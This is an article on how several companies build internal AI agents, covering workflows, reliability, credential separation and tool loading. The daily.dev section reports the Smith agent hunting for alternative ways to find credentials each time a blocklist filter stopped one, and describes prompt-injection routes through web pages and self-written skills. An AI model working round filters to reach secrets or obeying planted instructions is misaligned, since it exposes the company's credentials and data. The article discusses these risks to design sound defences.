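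The old system had failed in a less harmful way. When people forgot the emoji, a reviewer wasted a moment opening a finished pull request, but nobody overlooked an open one. The agent's prompt also had no step for removing a mark, so an error would stay until a person noticed it. Small error rates can therefore build up. If an agent wrongly marked an open request on 1% of its checks, and checked it 20 times before anyone merged it, the chance of a false mark would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. (Larson says only that the errors happened "sometimes".)

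He solved the problem with a code-driven workflow, in which an agent's configuration names a Python script to run in place of the model. The script has the same tools and trigger information as the model would, and it can still call a model for a single step. For the marks, the code only has to read the status from GitHub and add the emoji if it is "merged" or "closed".

Engineers review the scripts like any other code, so nobody can change a scripted workflow without a colleague seeing it, as they could with open prompts. However, the employees who own a workflow may no longer be able to change it themselves. Review also matters because a script can import new software libraries as well as use the approved tools, so the tool list alone does not limit what it can do.

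### Whether to write the script first

Imprint's rule is to start every workflow with a prompt and rewrite it as code if the model proves too unreliable or too slow. One objection is that the pull request workflow never needed a model, because GitHub records whether a pull request is merged and a program can read that record correctly every time. On this view, a company should first work out which steps need judgement and write ordinary code for the rest, without waiting for the model to make mistakes in front of staff.

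One argument for the rule is that a prompt is easier to start with. Once a company has a service connected to many tools, someone can describe a task in a few sentences and see the same day whether the result is useful. Writing a script means working out the right commands for both Slack and GitHub, and that time is wasted if nobody wants the result. People who cannot program can also write a first version as a prompt.

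Larson reports that Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can almost always turn a prompt into a working script at the first attempt. A company that starts with the model can therefore easily switch to a script later, but it could just as easily start with the script. Starting with the model then makes most sense when nobody yet knows what the steps should be. For a task as clear as the pull request marks, a company loses little by asking for the script straight away, and its staff never see the false marks.

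Larson's second example fits his rule better. *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks* (April 2026) describes an agent that handled alerts from Dependabot, a GitHub service that reports security flaws in the software components a company uses. The agent had to pick out the critical alerts, find who was responsible for the affected code and notify them in Slack.

Around March 2026, Larson replaced the agent's model, GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.4. The newer model was good at finding the responsible people, using the same clues a person would, such as who had recently changed the code. But it still let through some high-severity alerts and even a few medium-severity ones, despite repeated prompt rewrites and many capitalised warnings. Larson held off using the agent more widely because colleagues would soon have complained about the needless interruptions.

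In the new version, a script reads the severity of each alert and keeps only the critical ones that need action. It groups these by repository and passes them to an agent that finds the owners, and a second agent writes the Slack message. Larson says this works "100% of the time", which is plausible for the filter because it only reads a label in the incoming data. The choice of owner still depends on a model's judgement and can be wrong.

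The early version with the model in control was useful because it showed which part of the task was difficult. Upgrading the model improved the step that needed judgement but left the simple rule unreliable, so waiting for a better model would have been a poor plan for the filter. Larson also considered using a second model call to check each message before it went out. He expected that to work, but one line of code could prevent the same mistake without the extra call. He now starts with an agent to learn how a task works, then gradually moves the task into code until the model does only the part it is good at. He gives the coding agent the prompt and records of recent runs, and usually has replacement code within minutes.

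### Building with the people who do the work

Larson spent much of his career building platforms, the shared systems that other engineers use, and says he still wants to believe that a good platform will attract users. At Imprint, he found that it attracted only a few enthusiasts. The engineers succeeded by choosing a process that caused a lot of trouble and building a first version with the people who knew it best. They then made sure that the team could extend the result, and watched whether anyone used it.

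Larson's list of successes includes agents that sort incoming tickets, give first responses to routine legal and compliance questions, and draft weekly updates from code changes and Slack messages. Each needed someone who understood the work, someone with experience of AI tools, and attention to ordinary IT problems such as user accounts. One or two people may cover all three in a small company, but a large one may need three departments to cooperate, which he considers much harder.

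Knowledge of the work can help people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Make no assumptions*, Larson (2026) describes asking an agent to analyse trends in Imprint's technical incidents. The result showed fewer data-related incidents than he expected, so he compared it with the discussions in Slack. The incident tool had returned only incidents assigned to a team, which left out about half of the relevant ones. OpenAI's analysts face the same kind of plausible error with similar tables. Someone who did not follow Imprint's incidents could have accepted the figures and set a team to work on the wrong problem.

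The evidence that this approach works better than a platform is one executive's experience, and Imprint did not compare the two side by side. The approach is also slow, and as of January 2026 Larson had not found a way to improve the less well understood workflows without an engineer studying each one. He thought the solution to this problem would determine whether internal agents automate only common tasks or also the many rare ones that a few people do.

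### From small workflows to coding agents

During 2026 Imprint's agents took on more work, and the company began to treat bad organisational context as a danger. Larson's *Refactoring internal documentation in Notion* describes a clean-up in February. Employees had started finding information mainly through Notion's AI search, which could bring up a wrong passage from a page that nobody would have opened by hand. Larson wrote a script to find pages that no one had edited for a long time, along with any pages beneath them, and archived about 1,500 where the search could not find them, all in about eight hours. Age is only a rough guide to a page's accuracy, but he had decided that stale and duplicate pages were worse than none. One of Imprint's managers later added agents that update the documentation when the code changes.

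By June an agent was sorting all incoming issues from the customer operations team, with people handling the unusual cases. It had limited access to the company's data warehouse, so it could estimate how many customers a problem affected. In the same month Imprint replaced Jira with Linear, another task tracker, partly because agents could work with Linear more easily.

From July to October, engineers built a service called `fleet`, which runs coding agents in the cloud. The agents can start work when a test fails or a reviewer leaves a comment, even if the engineer's laptop is closed. Larson says they built the first version quickly, but few people adopted the service until it was better than running agents on their own machines. In his busiest seven days, he merged 170 pull requests, 153 of them written by agents on `fleet`. He warns that such counts are useful only for raising questions,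 and that many of his changes were simpler than those of Imprint's senior engineers.

Imprint also changed access in September, when it introduced an internal server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. Through it, an agent can read all of the company's product configuration and propose changes. Software checks each proposal for safety, but a person with the right role must approve it through a separate web interface that agents do not use. Compared with the tool lists of 2025, this approach strictly limits changes but not reading. Employees no longer need accounts on many of the underlying systems, and the agents in Slack can use the same information to investigate problems.

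The pull request channel also changed. By October, software was labelling every mention of a pull request in Slack with its state, such as failing tests or ready to merge. The median review time had risen from about 33 minutes to 77 in two years, so Imprint added a "small change" label for pull requests that colleagues could approve quickly. To qualify, a pull request must have fewer than 1,000 lines and no serious findings from an automated reviewer, and its author must have merged at least ten earlier changes to the same service. It must also avoid shared code and touch only a few services.

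One agent reviews small changes. It may approve a change or leave it alone, but it never comments, because engineers had been wasting time on comments from a colleague's agent that the colleague might not agree with. The build system, which tests each change, decides whether a request qualifies, and people cannot alter its result. In the early results, about 10% of changes qualified.

Larson soon concluded that slow approval had been only part of the problem. Many pull requests were hard to approve because reviewers could not tell what the agent had tested. Since October, each pull request has had to include a file where the agent lists how it verified the change and what it could not verify. Engineers use these gaps to decide which testing tools to build next.

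This resembles the check on finished runs that Imprint lacked in January, except that the agent that did the work also writes the report. The software can check that the file exists but not whether it is true. Imprint's separate automated reviewer and usual tests can catch some false or incomplete reports. By late November, though, Larson was mostly reading the verification files and using them to decide whether to look at the code more closely, so a misleading file could steer him away from the change that most needed his attention.

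Larson had also become less keen on letting everyone write their own instructions. In 2025 he had encouraged staff to copy useful sections from one another's prompts. By October 2026 he was trying to remove duplicate guidance from the company's code repositories because conflicting versions misled the agents. A central process now maintains one set of guidance for each main area of the code. Some colleagues are sceptical about how far this should go, and Larson thinks they have a point, since the best techniques of 2027 may come from teams that are still free to experiment.

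## How much work to give one agent: four company assistants and a survey

Imprint gives most of its agents one small task each. Other companies have built a single assistant for many kinds of staff requests. It often starts with a narrow job and grows as colleagues ask for more, and each addition gives its builders more to maintain.

### Abnormal: a side project that grew to 300 roles

The cybersecurity company Abnormal AI started its assistant, Nora, with no particular job in mind. *Nora, Our First Agent Employee* (Shankar, 2026) describes connecting OpenAI's GPT-4o to Slack as a side project in May 2024. The bot could not look anything up and relied on a long, fixed prompt about the company. When engineers asked how to deploy a service, it confidently suggested commands that contradicted the official instructions, which it could not access. Shankar writes that a bad answer is worse than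 no answer for an engineer fixing a fault in a live system.

The first use that lasted was much narrower: creating Jira tickets from Slack conversations. Slack's own link to Jira copied the whole conversation into a ticket, whereas Nora could pick out the request and choose the right project and priority. Staff saw colleagues using it and began to do the same. Support teams then started using Nora to search product documents, where even a wrong answer saved time if it linked to the right page.

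Other teams asked for Nora in their own channels, and Abnormal connected more sources. When no help article covered a customer's question, Nora surprised its builders by working out the answer from the product's source code, which Abnormal had connected for the engineers. Nobody choosing sources for a support agent would have thought to include the code. Abnormal took this as a reason to give Nora broad access to data, within its access rules, instead of selecting a few sources for each task.

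Nora now has more than 300 "personas", each of which sets the goal, tools and data sources for one Slack channel or workflow. One persona answers questions in support channels. Another watches the calendars of several hundred staff and emails them a briefing before each customer meeting. Shankar reports about 1,000 Slack requests and more than 200 pull requests a day, but not how many answers were right or how many code changes engineers accepted.

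As the job grew, Abnormal removed much of the original design. Early models lost track when they had many tools, so a central agent passed each request to a specialist agent for Slack, Jira or GitHub, with its own tools and prompts. Stronger models made this unnecessary, and the company replaced the specialists with one agent that has a few general tools, such as a flexible search for each data source and a place to run code it writes. Shankar says this cut the number of tools by 90%. This is good evidence that the simpler design works well enough to keep, but not that it is more accurate, because there are no error rates from before and after the change.

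The access rules have grown instead. Nora has its own login, like a new employee, and when someone asks it a question, it has only the permissions that it and that person share. It can't open a private Google document unless someone has also shared it with Nora. Background jobs run on Nora's own permissions, with adjustments for the task.

Abnormal also limits what Nora can change. Nora can create a Jira ticket in response to a request from a help channel, and can propose a code change when the request comes from an engineering workflow. If it reads a sensitive source, it loses some of its write tools for the rest of that run. Shankar calls maintaining these rules across every connected system "non-trivial". The main danger is that an attacker could get the agent to move information from a private place to a more public one. An agent that reads one system and writes to another has one such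 route to check, while an agent that can read and write in eight systems has 56 (8 × 7).

### Domu: several bots, then one

Domu makes call-centre software. Its chief executive wanted an agent to answer questions about company data, such as how many calls the company had handled the day before. In *Our learnings creating our first AI colleague in Slack*, Choate describes building one in a few days. Colleagues soon asked whether it could also read customer records, remember last week's conversation, help with sales deals and send emails for them.

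Each request seemed reasonable, and Choate first responded by building more bots. Domu ended up with separate bots for data, sales coaching, expenses and recruitment, each with its own Slack channel, code, prompt and connections. Choate calls the result a "maintenance nightmare". If several bots each have their own code for reading a Slack conversation, for example, an engineer may have to fix the same fault several times. Staff were also unsure which bot to ask about a deal that involved both a customer record and an invoice.

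Choate merged the bots into one assistant, Clementino, which works out what a request needs and passes it to one or more of six specialists. These cover sales, finance, client operations, engineering, recruitment and general company knowledge. Before Clementino creates an invoice or sends an email or confidentiality agreement, it shows a full preview in Slack and waits for a person to approve it. Choate says this made the team comfortable letting agents act for them.

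Clementino resembles the first version of Nora, which Abnormal abandoned. Both use specialist agents, although Domu divides them by department and Abnormal divided them by application. Staff now have one place to ask, but the boundaries between specialists still exist inside the system. Choate found that the hardest part was deciding where one agent's responsibility ended and how to hand over a request without losing information.

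Domu reports more than 1,500 conversations and 700 hours saved in one month, for a team of 20. That is 35 hours per person, or about 28 minutes per conversation. Choate does not explain the estimate. The figures come from the month after Domu launched its first agent, so they can't show whether merging the bots helped.

### Moon Bot: one assistant with three levels of access

At Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, answering one question could mean searching activity logs, user records and code in three separate systems. The company's *Building Moon Bot* (2026) describes an assistant that brings all three into a single Slack conversation. Support staff can ask how a feature behaves, and engineers can ask about code they don't know. The bot turned out to be just as useful for business figures, such as the number of new paying users last month, because it was already connected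 to the data it needed.

Moon Bot learns a new area from a "skill", a text file with instructions for using a particular program or navigating some code. Each skill takes only one file, so it is easy to widen the bot's job. Hugging Face says writing good skills is the hardest part, and someone also has to update them when the code or the database changes.

The company widened the job without giving every user the same access. Any employee can ask Moon Bot about code and public web traffic. Staff who already have access to the logs can also query them through the bot, and only those with database access can query user records. Each access level runs under a separate account on the bot's computer with its own credentials, so if the model is misled while answering an ordinary employee, it has no password for the user database. If the bot cannot check someone's level, it gives them the lowest.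 A separate copy that answers questions on GitHub has no credentials for Slack, the logs or the database.

These controls also take work to maintain, and shared memory could undermine them. Moon Bot can search a record of its last 200 interactions and their outcomes, across all conversations. Hugging Face does not say whether the access levels apply to this record. If they don't, an employee with basic access might learn what the bot had found for a colleague with access to user records. The company describes several additions, including a weekly report and a check for problems after each software release, but does not mention merging or removing anything.

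### Two and a half weeks for the bot, two years for the data

A small education company found that most of the work lay beneath the assistant. Its builder, who posts as meryll_dindin, described the project in Hacker News' *One Brain to Query*, an April 2026 discussion on a website for programmers. The bot answers questions from a data warehouse, 250,000 Google Drive files, support tickets and the company's code. It took two and a half weeks to build, while the data infrastructure took two years, or about 40 times as long. (The builder gives the company's size as 30 people, although the title of the post says 60.)

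According to a passage that a reader quoted from the post, the infrastructure copies data from the customer database, the support system and a dozen other tools into one warehouse, and holds a description of every column in every table. Without these, an agent "will write SQL that looks right and returns wrong numbers", the problem OpenAI had with Kepler. Pulumi makes software for managing cloud systems, and its *How We Built Platybot*, about a similar assistant, also calls the AI the easy part. In a survey for Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, the most common obstacles were connecting agents to existing systems (46%) and data access and quality (42%).

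A bot that answers questions about everything therefore depends on everyone who changes the data. One Hacker News reader who had built a similar system asked how the company kept its descriptions current when somebody removed a column. Dividing the work among several bots can lead to inconsistent answers. Another reader's former employer had three bots whose answers differed slightly, depending on which passage of a document each had found.

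### What deployed agents looked like in 2025

Four companies' accounts cannot show what is typical. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in full or pilot use. Every question was optional, so most figures come from fewer than 86 responses.

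| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| It runs fewer than five | 47% | The same 60 |
| The team uses a model with no extra training | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| Another model checks it | 52% | The same 31 |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% | The same 31 |

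The summary of the study describes 74% of agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. However, respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many use human checks. The base is also small. Even with a random sample of 31, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. (There is also a small inconsistency in the 68% figure, which the summary gives for "at most 10" steps and the main text for "fewer than 10".)

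The sample was not random. Pan and colleagues recruited people at events about agents, through online communities and through their own contacts, and some companies' policies kept them from taking part. The results differed between the interviewed teams and the survey respondents. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 had written their own agent software, but 61% of the survey respondents used a ready-made framework. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents, whereas 15 of the 20 interviewed teams served outside customers. The 70% figure for models without extra training therefore comes mostly from products for customers, not internal agents.

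Studying only systems in use is also a problem, because failed projects might have been just as simple. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, agents ran for more steps. They take this as a sign that teams deliberately tighten limits before release, which fits what they heard in interviews. Another possible explanation is that ambitious prototypes are less likely to be released. Pan and colleagues did not follow systems over time, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

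The study's 2026 conference version uses the same data, as does *Characterizing Agents in Production*, which presents the project under another name. Pan and colleagues say they are working on a follow-up that inspects live systems. Other recent studies are hard to compare with theirs. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on interviews about software development with 16 people at 12 companies, and *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, 2026) reviews 234 conference talks. Many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models can do more on their own, so companies may since have relaxed their limits.

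### Why the number of steps matters

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to finish a task, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and one failed step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of failure at another, the chance of success is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, it is *pⁿ*. For the agent to succeed 95% of the time over ten steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

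This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent notices and repairs some of its errors. If it repairs a share *r* of them, each step in effect succeeds with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 98%, the chances of finishing correctly are:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |
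| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

An agent that repairs nine errors in ten can therefore run for 100 steps as reliably as one that repairs none can run for ten. But it can repair only the errors it notices, and some mistakes, such as Kepler's queries on the wrong table, give no sign of error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4 did, but still struggled in settings without clear feedback, which include a good deal of office work.

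Differences between tasks also change the calculation. If half of an agent's tasks are easy and never fail, while the other half have a 4% chance of failure at every step, a step still succeeds 98% of the time averaged over all the tasks, but about 51% of 100-step tasks succeed instead of 13%. In the totals, the risk would also appear to fall as the work went on, because the hard tasks fail early and most of those still running are easy.

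This problem has also arisen in research measuring agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each further minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026 because the risk seemed to fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results pooled from different tasks cannot establish that the risk falls, for the reason in the example above, but that repeated runs of the same tasks can.

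The risk can also rise if an early mistake leaves the model working from false information. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that failures accelerated in long runs, with performance sometimes collapsing within 16 steps of the agent's own choosing. It recommends that companies measure reliability on their own tasks and assume long runs will do worse than simple multiplication suggests.

Human checks help by dividing a long run into short ones. A 30-step task with a 98% chance of success at each step succeeds about 55% of the time if no errors are corrected. If a person reviews each batch of ten steps and corrects four out of five faulty batches, the chance that a batch still contains an error falls from about 18% to 3.7%, and the whole task succeeds about 89% of the time. This may be one reason so many of the surveyed agents stop for a person within ten steps.

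### Narrow jobs and stronger models

Abnormal's experience is some of the best evidence that stronger models make narrow designs obsolete. The specialist agents that kept weaker models on task had become an obstacle, and broad access led to uses that nobody had planned. Domu's users also needed answers that spanned more than one bot's area.

Abnormal removed specialist software but kept many specific jobs. Each persona still has a goal, tools and data sources for one channel or workflow, and the rules on what it may change depend on the request. A stronger model can choose between Slack and Jira without help, but someone still has to decide, and tell it, who is responsible for a meeting briefing and whether the company wants support requests to lead to code changes.

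Stronger models don't always reduce upkeep. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had prompts and tests that relied on how a particular model behaved. A newer model could break them, so these teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. Imprint's security alerts still needed a filter written in code after a model upgrade.

Giving each agent a narrow job is not enough to make it easy to maintain. Domu's separate bots each had a clear subject but were still hard to maintain, because each had its own code and connections. Imprint runs many small agents on one service, and Abnormal does much the same with its personas. This evidence suggests that a company does best to run its agents on shared software and keep each agent's job specific. But none of these companies has published the hours it spends on maintenance, so this conclusion rests on their builders' impressions.

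### A test for a maintainable job

Before building an agent, a company can ask whether the job has a named owner and a result someone can check, and whether there is a known way to switch the agent off.

The agent's owner should be one person, because a complaint to a whole department can easily go unanswered. That person needs to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad result, and have the authority to change the agent's instructions and access. If the owner leaves, the company should appoint a new one or stop the agent. Otherwise the agent may keep following an outdated routing table.

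A result is checkable if somebody can compare it with a right answer or a clear standard. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) reports about 95% accuracy on data questions at Anthropic. The company could estimate the risk of a wrong answer, about one in 20, because it had agreed definitions and a set of test questions. A customer briefing is harder to judge, because a reader can follow its citations but may not notice what it left out.

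Logs also help people check an agent's answers. *Institutional knowledge doesn't scale*, from the software company incident.io, describes a data agent that records every query and the reference material it consulted. Without that record, someone checking an answer couldn't tell whether it was correctly sourced or merely plausible.

Switching an agent off means stopping whatever starts it, withdrawing the credentials it no longer needs and telling staff how to do the work without it. Shared software makes this harder. If Abnormal withdrew Nora's login to stop one faulty persona, it would probably stop many others too, so it needs a way to disable that persona alone. Hugging Face can shut down Moon Bot's GitHub copy without affecting the one in Slack. The owner should test switching the agent off before staff depend on it, because turning off a chat channel may leave a scheduled job running.

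Here is how the test might apply to two jobs from these companies and one vague request:

| Job | Possible owner | Checking a result | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a Slack conversation into a ticket (Nora) | Helpdesk manager | See whether the ticket has the right project, priority and request | Disable ticket creation; staff file tickets by hand |
| Warn of problems after a software release (Moon Bot) | Release engineer | Compare the warning with the logs | Stop the monitor; engineers check the logs |
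| "Help the sales team" | Unclear | No agreed standard | Unclear, since staff may use it for many things |

The sales job is easier to maintain if the company divides it into smaller tasks, such as preparing meeting briefings and updating customer records. One assistant can still do both, as long as the company can turn off the record updates and keep the briefings.

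## daily.dev's Smith: an early release and the credentials it exposed

The company daily.dev, which runs a news feed for software developers, gave its assistant wide access almost at once, whereas Nora's builders added access over about two years, as colleagues asked for more. Shamun's *We built an org-wide AI agent in 4 days* describes the daily.dev assistant, Smith, which staff message in Slack. The company released Smith internally on 12 March 2026, four days after the first commit (a saved set of code changes), and spent the next three weeks repairing it.

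Before Smith, employees who needed data usually had to ask the company's data analyst. Shamun writes that Smith can reach "basically everything". It can query several databases, read code, moderate posts, control a web browser and run jobs on a schedule.

Two people built Smith, and coding agents, mainly Codex, wrote most of its 29,000 lines of code, nearly ten times the size of Imprint's service. The developers wrote specifications and reviewed the tests more closely than the code. Ten consecutive commits, out of the project's 118, went into fixing how Smith used GitHub credentials.

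### One process for every employee

Smith handled all employees' requests in a single running program. OpenClaw, software for running an AI assistant through chat, had given the team the idea of doing everything by message. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* limits each installation to one person or a group whose members trust each other, because everyone who can message an agent can use its tools. The team at daily.dev wanted one shared agent that would apply different permissions to different colleagues, which is harder.

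In an invented example of what can go wrong, the GitHub program on the agent's computer remembers only one login at a time. Ana and Ben have linked their GitHub accounts, but Cara has not, so the agent should only read code for her.

| Time | Event | Stored login | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana asks for a correction to a web page | Ana | The agent starts work with the right access |
| 10:01 | Ben asks for a change to another project | Ben | Ben's login replaces Ana's |
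| 10:02 | The agent tries to save Ana's correction | Ben | GitHub refuses it or records it as Ben's |
| 10:05 | Cara asks the agent to delete an old file | Ben | The agent deletes it, using access Cara doesn't have |

Logging out after each request would stop Cara from using Ben's account but would not help Ana, because her request and Ben's overlapped. The software has to attach the right credential to each command and must not store credentials where another request could use them. Imprint's stateless service avoids part of this problem, but a stateless service can still mix up users if it runs another program that saves logins.

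Smith ran commands to check whether it was logged in to GitHub, and these changed the login state that everyone shared, so one person's request could disrupt the next person's. Sometimes the shared read-only credential carried over into a request from someone with wider access, and sometimes the previous user's permission to make changes did.

Employees are likely to complain when they get too little access, because their task fails, but not when they get too much, because the task succeeds. The logs may also show the wrong person's name. A team that relies on complaints to find faults will therefore tend to miss the more dangerous ones. Giving someone too much access in this way is also a version of the confused deputy problem in which nobody has to trick the program.

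Security specialists had warned about the danger before Smith's release. OWASP, which publishes free security guidance, announced a list of ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates one of them with a customer-support agent that reuses an administrator's credential from an earlier task and opens restricted HR data.

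### Separating the credentials

The team set up three levels of GitHub access:

- By default, Smith uses a shared credential that can only read.
- A second credential lets it write, but only to the repository where it keeps its own notes.
- An employee can link a personal GitHub account through OAuth, a standard way to grant an application access without giving it a password. Smith then gets that employee's level of access.

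The default level is a service account, and the personal level is pass-through access. The second level follows least privilege closely, since Smith can save what it has learned but can't change the company's product.

These levels only worked once the team stopped credentials carrying over. The software now supplies GitHub credentials for one turn (a single message and the work Smith does to answer it). Smith can also now use a dedicated tool to check its current access without running commands that might change the shared login.

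Each of the other passwords and keys has a list of who may use it. When a command needs one of these secrets, software checks the list, decrypts the secret and passes it to the command. Before the model receives the command's output, the software replaces every copy of the secret in it with a placeholder. Otherwise, the model could repeat the secret in a Slack reply or save it in a note.

The order of replacement matters too. Suppose one secret is `blue` and another is `blue-falcon`. If the software replaces `blue` with a placeholder first, the longer secret no longer matches the list, and `-falcon` stays visible. Smith's software therefore replaces the longest secrets first. It still finds only exact matches, so it would miss a secret that a program had printed in a different form.

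The software company Graphed avoids this weakness by keeping real secrets out of its agents' environment. Each agent has only an ID that is useless elsewhere, so the commands it runs cannot print the real secret. All its web traffic passes through a proxy, a program that swaps the ID for the secret as a request leaves. A misled agent could still use the secret this way, so the proxy also restricts which websites each agent can contact and asks the user before allowing a new one.

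Smith runs its commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The agent itself runs outside the container, an arrangement Simon Willison calls an external sandbox. At daily.dev, this keeps the keys that the agent's software needs, such as those for its databases, away from the commands the model writes.

The container separates commands from the host computer but does not by itself separate one employee's work from another's. Shamun describes a single container for all commands, so a file left by one request might be readable in the next unless other controls prevent it. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for AI agents, instead gives each session of its internal agent a temporary virtual machine with its own files and network connection.

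Keeping users' credentials separate can take up a lot of disk space, as the same team had found with Huginn, its coding agent, though that is a smaller problem than a leaked credential. Shamun explains in *How we built a Linear coding agent* that Huginn has a separate home directory for each user's credentials. Each directory also collected its own copies of downloaded software, and five users filled about 25 GB before anyone noticed. The team now shares some of those files between users and runs regular clean-ups, though Shamun thinks the design needs another look.

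### Why a list of permitted things is safer

The team also wrote a filter that checks each command against a list of forbidden ones. When the filter blocked one way of finding a credential, the agent tended to look for another, which the team then added to the list. Shamun says the agent was trying to work out whether it had the access a task needed. The list could not cover every command this might lead the agent to try, and Shamun says the filter will never be complete.

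Smith's container, by contrast, receives only the environment variables on a list of permitted ones. Environment variables are named values that the computer passes to a program when it starts, and programs often receive passwords and settings this way.

Suppose the computer has 40 variables and Smith's commands need six of them. A list of forbidden variables would have to name the other 34. If an engineer later added the password for a payment system and forgot to update the list, every command would receive the password, and nothing would appear to be wrong. If the list instead named the six permitted variables, commands would not receive the new password unless someone added it to the list. If an engineer forgot to permit a variable Smith needed, a task would fail and the mistake would soon be noticed. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument in 1975, when they advised designers to refuse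 access by default and list the exceptions.

A forbidden list can also block harmless work. While Smith was helping to draft Shamun's article, the filter blocked the draft from being saved because the text quoted some of the forbidden commands. The next attempt accidentally ran commands quoted in the text and copied live environment variables into the file. The team noticed immediately. The permitted list would have been more useful protection here because it determines which variables a command can expose.

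However, Smith's container includes Python, and a list of permitted commands that includes Python allows almost anything a programmer could write in it. OpenClaw similarly warns that its own command approvals can't account for everything a permitted program might run, and recommends isolation where a company needs a firm boundary. It is easier to list the data, credentials and websites that a command can reach than to predict what the command will do.

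### Loading tools on demand

Smith has around 60 tools, including 15 for the browser and ten for managing secrets. At first, every request to the model included descriptions of all of them. This made the prompts long and expensive, and the agent sometimes used a complicated tool when a simple one would have worked.

The agent now starts each conversation with 18 tools and one more that loads others in bundles. There are six bundles:

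- browser control
- scheduled jobs
- queries in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse
- changes to data in BigQuery
- secrets and access rules
- Slack messaging

A bundle stays loaded for the rest of the conversation. If a salesperson asks for last month's advertising figures, the agent can load the BigQuery queries without loading the browser tools.

Shamun reports that this cut costs and kept the agent focused, but gives no measurements. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives some for a similar feature. An example with 58 tools uses about 55,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) before the conversation begins. In a slightly larger example, searching for tools as needed reduced the starting input from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

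Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. The stronger model gained less, which fits Abnormal's experience that newer models cope better with many tools. But models still become significantly worse at choosing tools once they have 30 to 50 available, according to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, *Tool search tool*. Smith's full set is above that range and its starting set is well below it.

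None of this limits Smith's access, because the agent decides when to load a bundle. If a web page contained a planted instruction to change data, the agent could load the tools for changing data and follow the instruction. Only the permission checks behind each tool could stop it. At Imprint, by contrast, engineers fix each agent's list of tools, and the model cannot add to it.

Loading on demand could become a security control if the software checked whether the employee was allowed to use a bundle before loading it. Without that check, the security benefits are small. An agent that hasn't loaded the tools for changing data is less likely to use them by accident, and Smith's logs record which tools were available at each call to the model, which would help someone investigating a mistake.

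### How one user could stop the agent for everyone

Sharing a process also made Smith less reliable. Employees began reporting that it had stopped answering, with no error message. The process was still running, but something had blocked its event loop, the part of the program that picks up each new piece of work. The server was set to restart Smith only if the process ended, so it did nothing.

The team's main remedy was a watchdog, a separate part of the program that should receive a signal from the main part every five seconds. If 30 seconds pass without one, the watchdog ends the process and the server restarts it. The team also added time limits for requests and a check from outside the program every ten seconds. Checking only that the program was running would have missed this fault, so the owner of an agent needs to check that it can still complete a request.

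Another fault arose in a conversation with the data analyst, Smith's heaviest user. The conversation had grown to more than 170 messages, and its results included database commands of 25 KB each. Smith's memory use kept rising until the whole computer, which had 15 GB of memory, froze. The team then capped memory at 6 GB for the web services, 4 GB for the scheduled jobs and 2 GB for the container. A part that exceeds its limit now restarts without freezing the computer.

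The length of the conversation cannot be the whole explanation. Even if each of the 170 messages had contained 25 KB of text, they would have totalled only about 4 MB, a tiny fraction of the computer's memory, so the software must have been storing or copying far more. Smith's underlying software is supposed to shorten long conversations, but the team does not know why this fails for the analyst, who still crashes the agent about once a week. The agent now recovers in seconds instead of minutes, but a restart can still interrupt colleagues' work.

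### Instructions that nobody reviews

Smith writes its own skills, the same kind of instruction file that Moon Bot uses. When it learns how to do a job during a conversation, it saves the method in a Git repository that the team calls the brain. By the time of Shamun's article, it had about 25 skills, none of them written by people. Anyone on the team can read the skills and see every change, but nobody reviews them systematically. Shamun says the team is betting that errors will be corrected as the skills are used.

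That is reasonable for a sales report, which a salesperson will read and may question, but riskier for a job that runs unattended. At three every morning, Smith searches for suspicious posting patterns and moderates the accounts it identifies. If a skill wrongly treated several posts in a new user's first hour as spam, Smith could penalise genuine users every night, and the people who noticed would be outside the company.

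Smith also browses the web to find new sources for the news feed, so an instruction that a stranger planted on a web page could end up in a skill, much as it could in Kepler's memory. Kepler asks the user to confirm a memory before saving it, but Shamun mentions no such step for Smith's skills.

Experiments give some reason to doubt skills that an agent writes for itself. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 automatically marked tasks. It compared how the agents did with no skills, with skills that a fresh session of the same agent had written beforehand, and with skills curated by people who knew the field.

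| Agent and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

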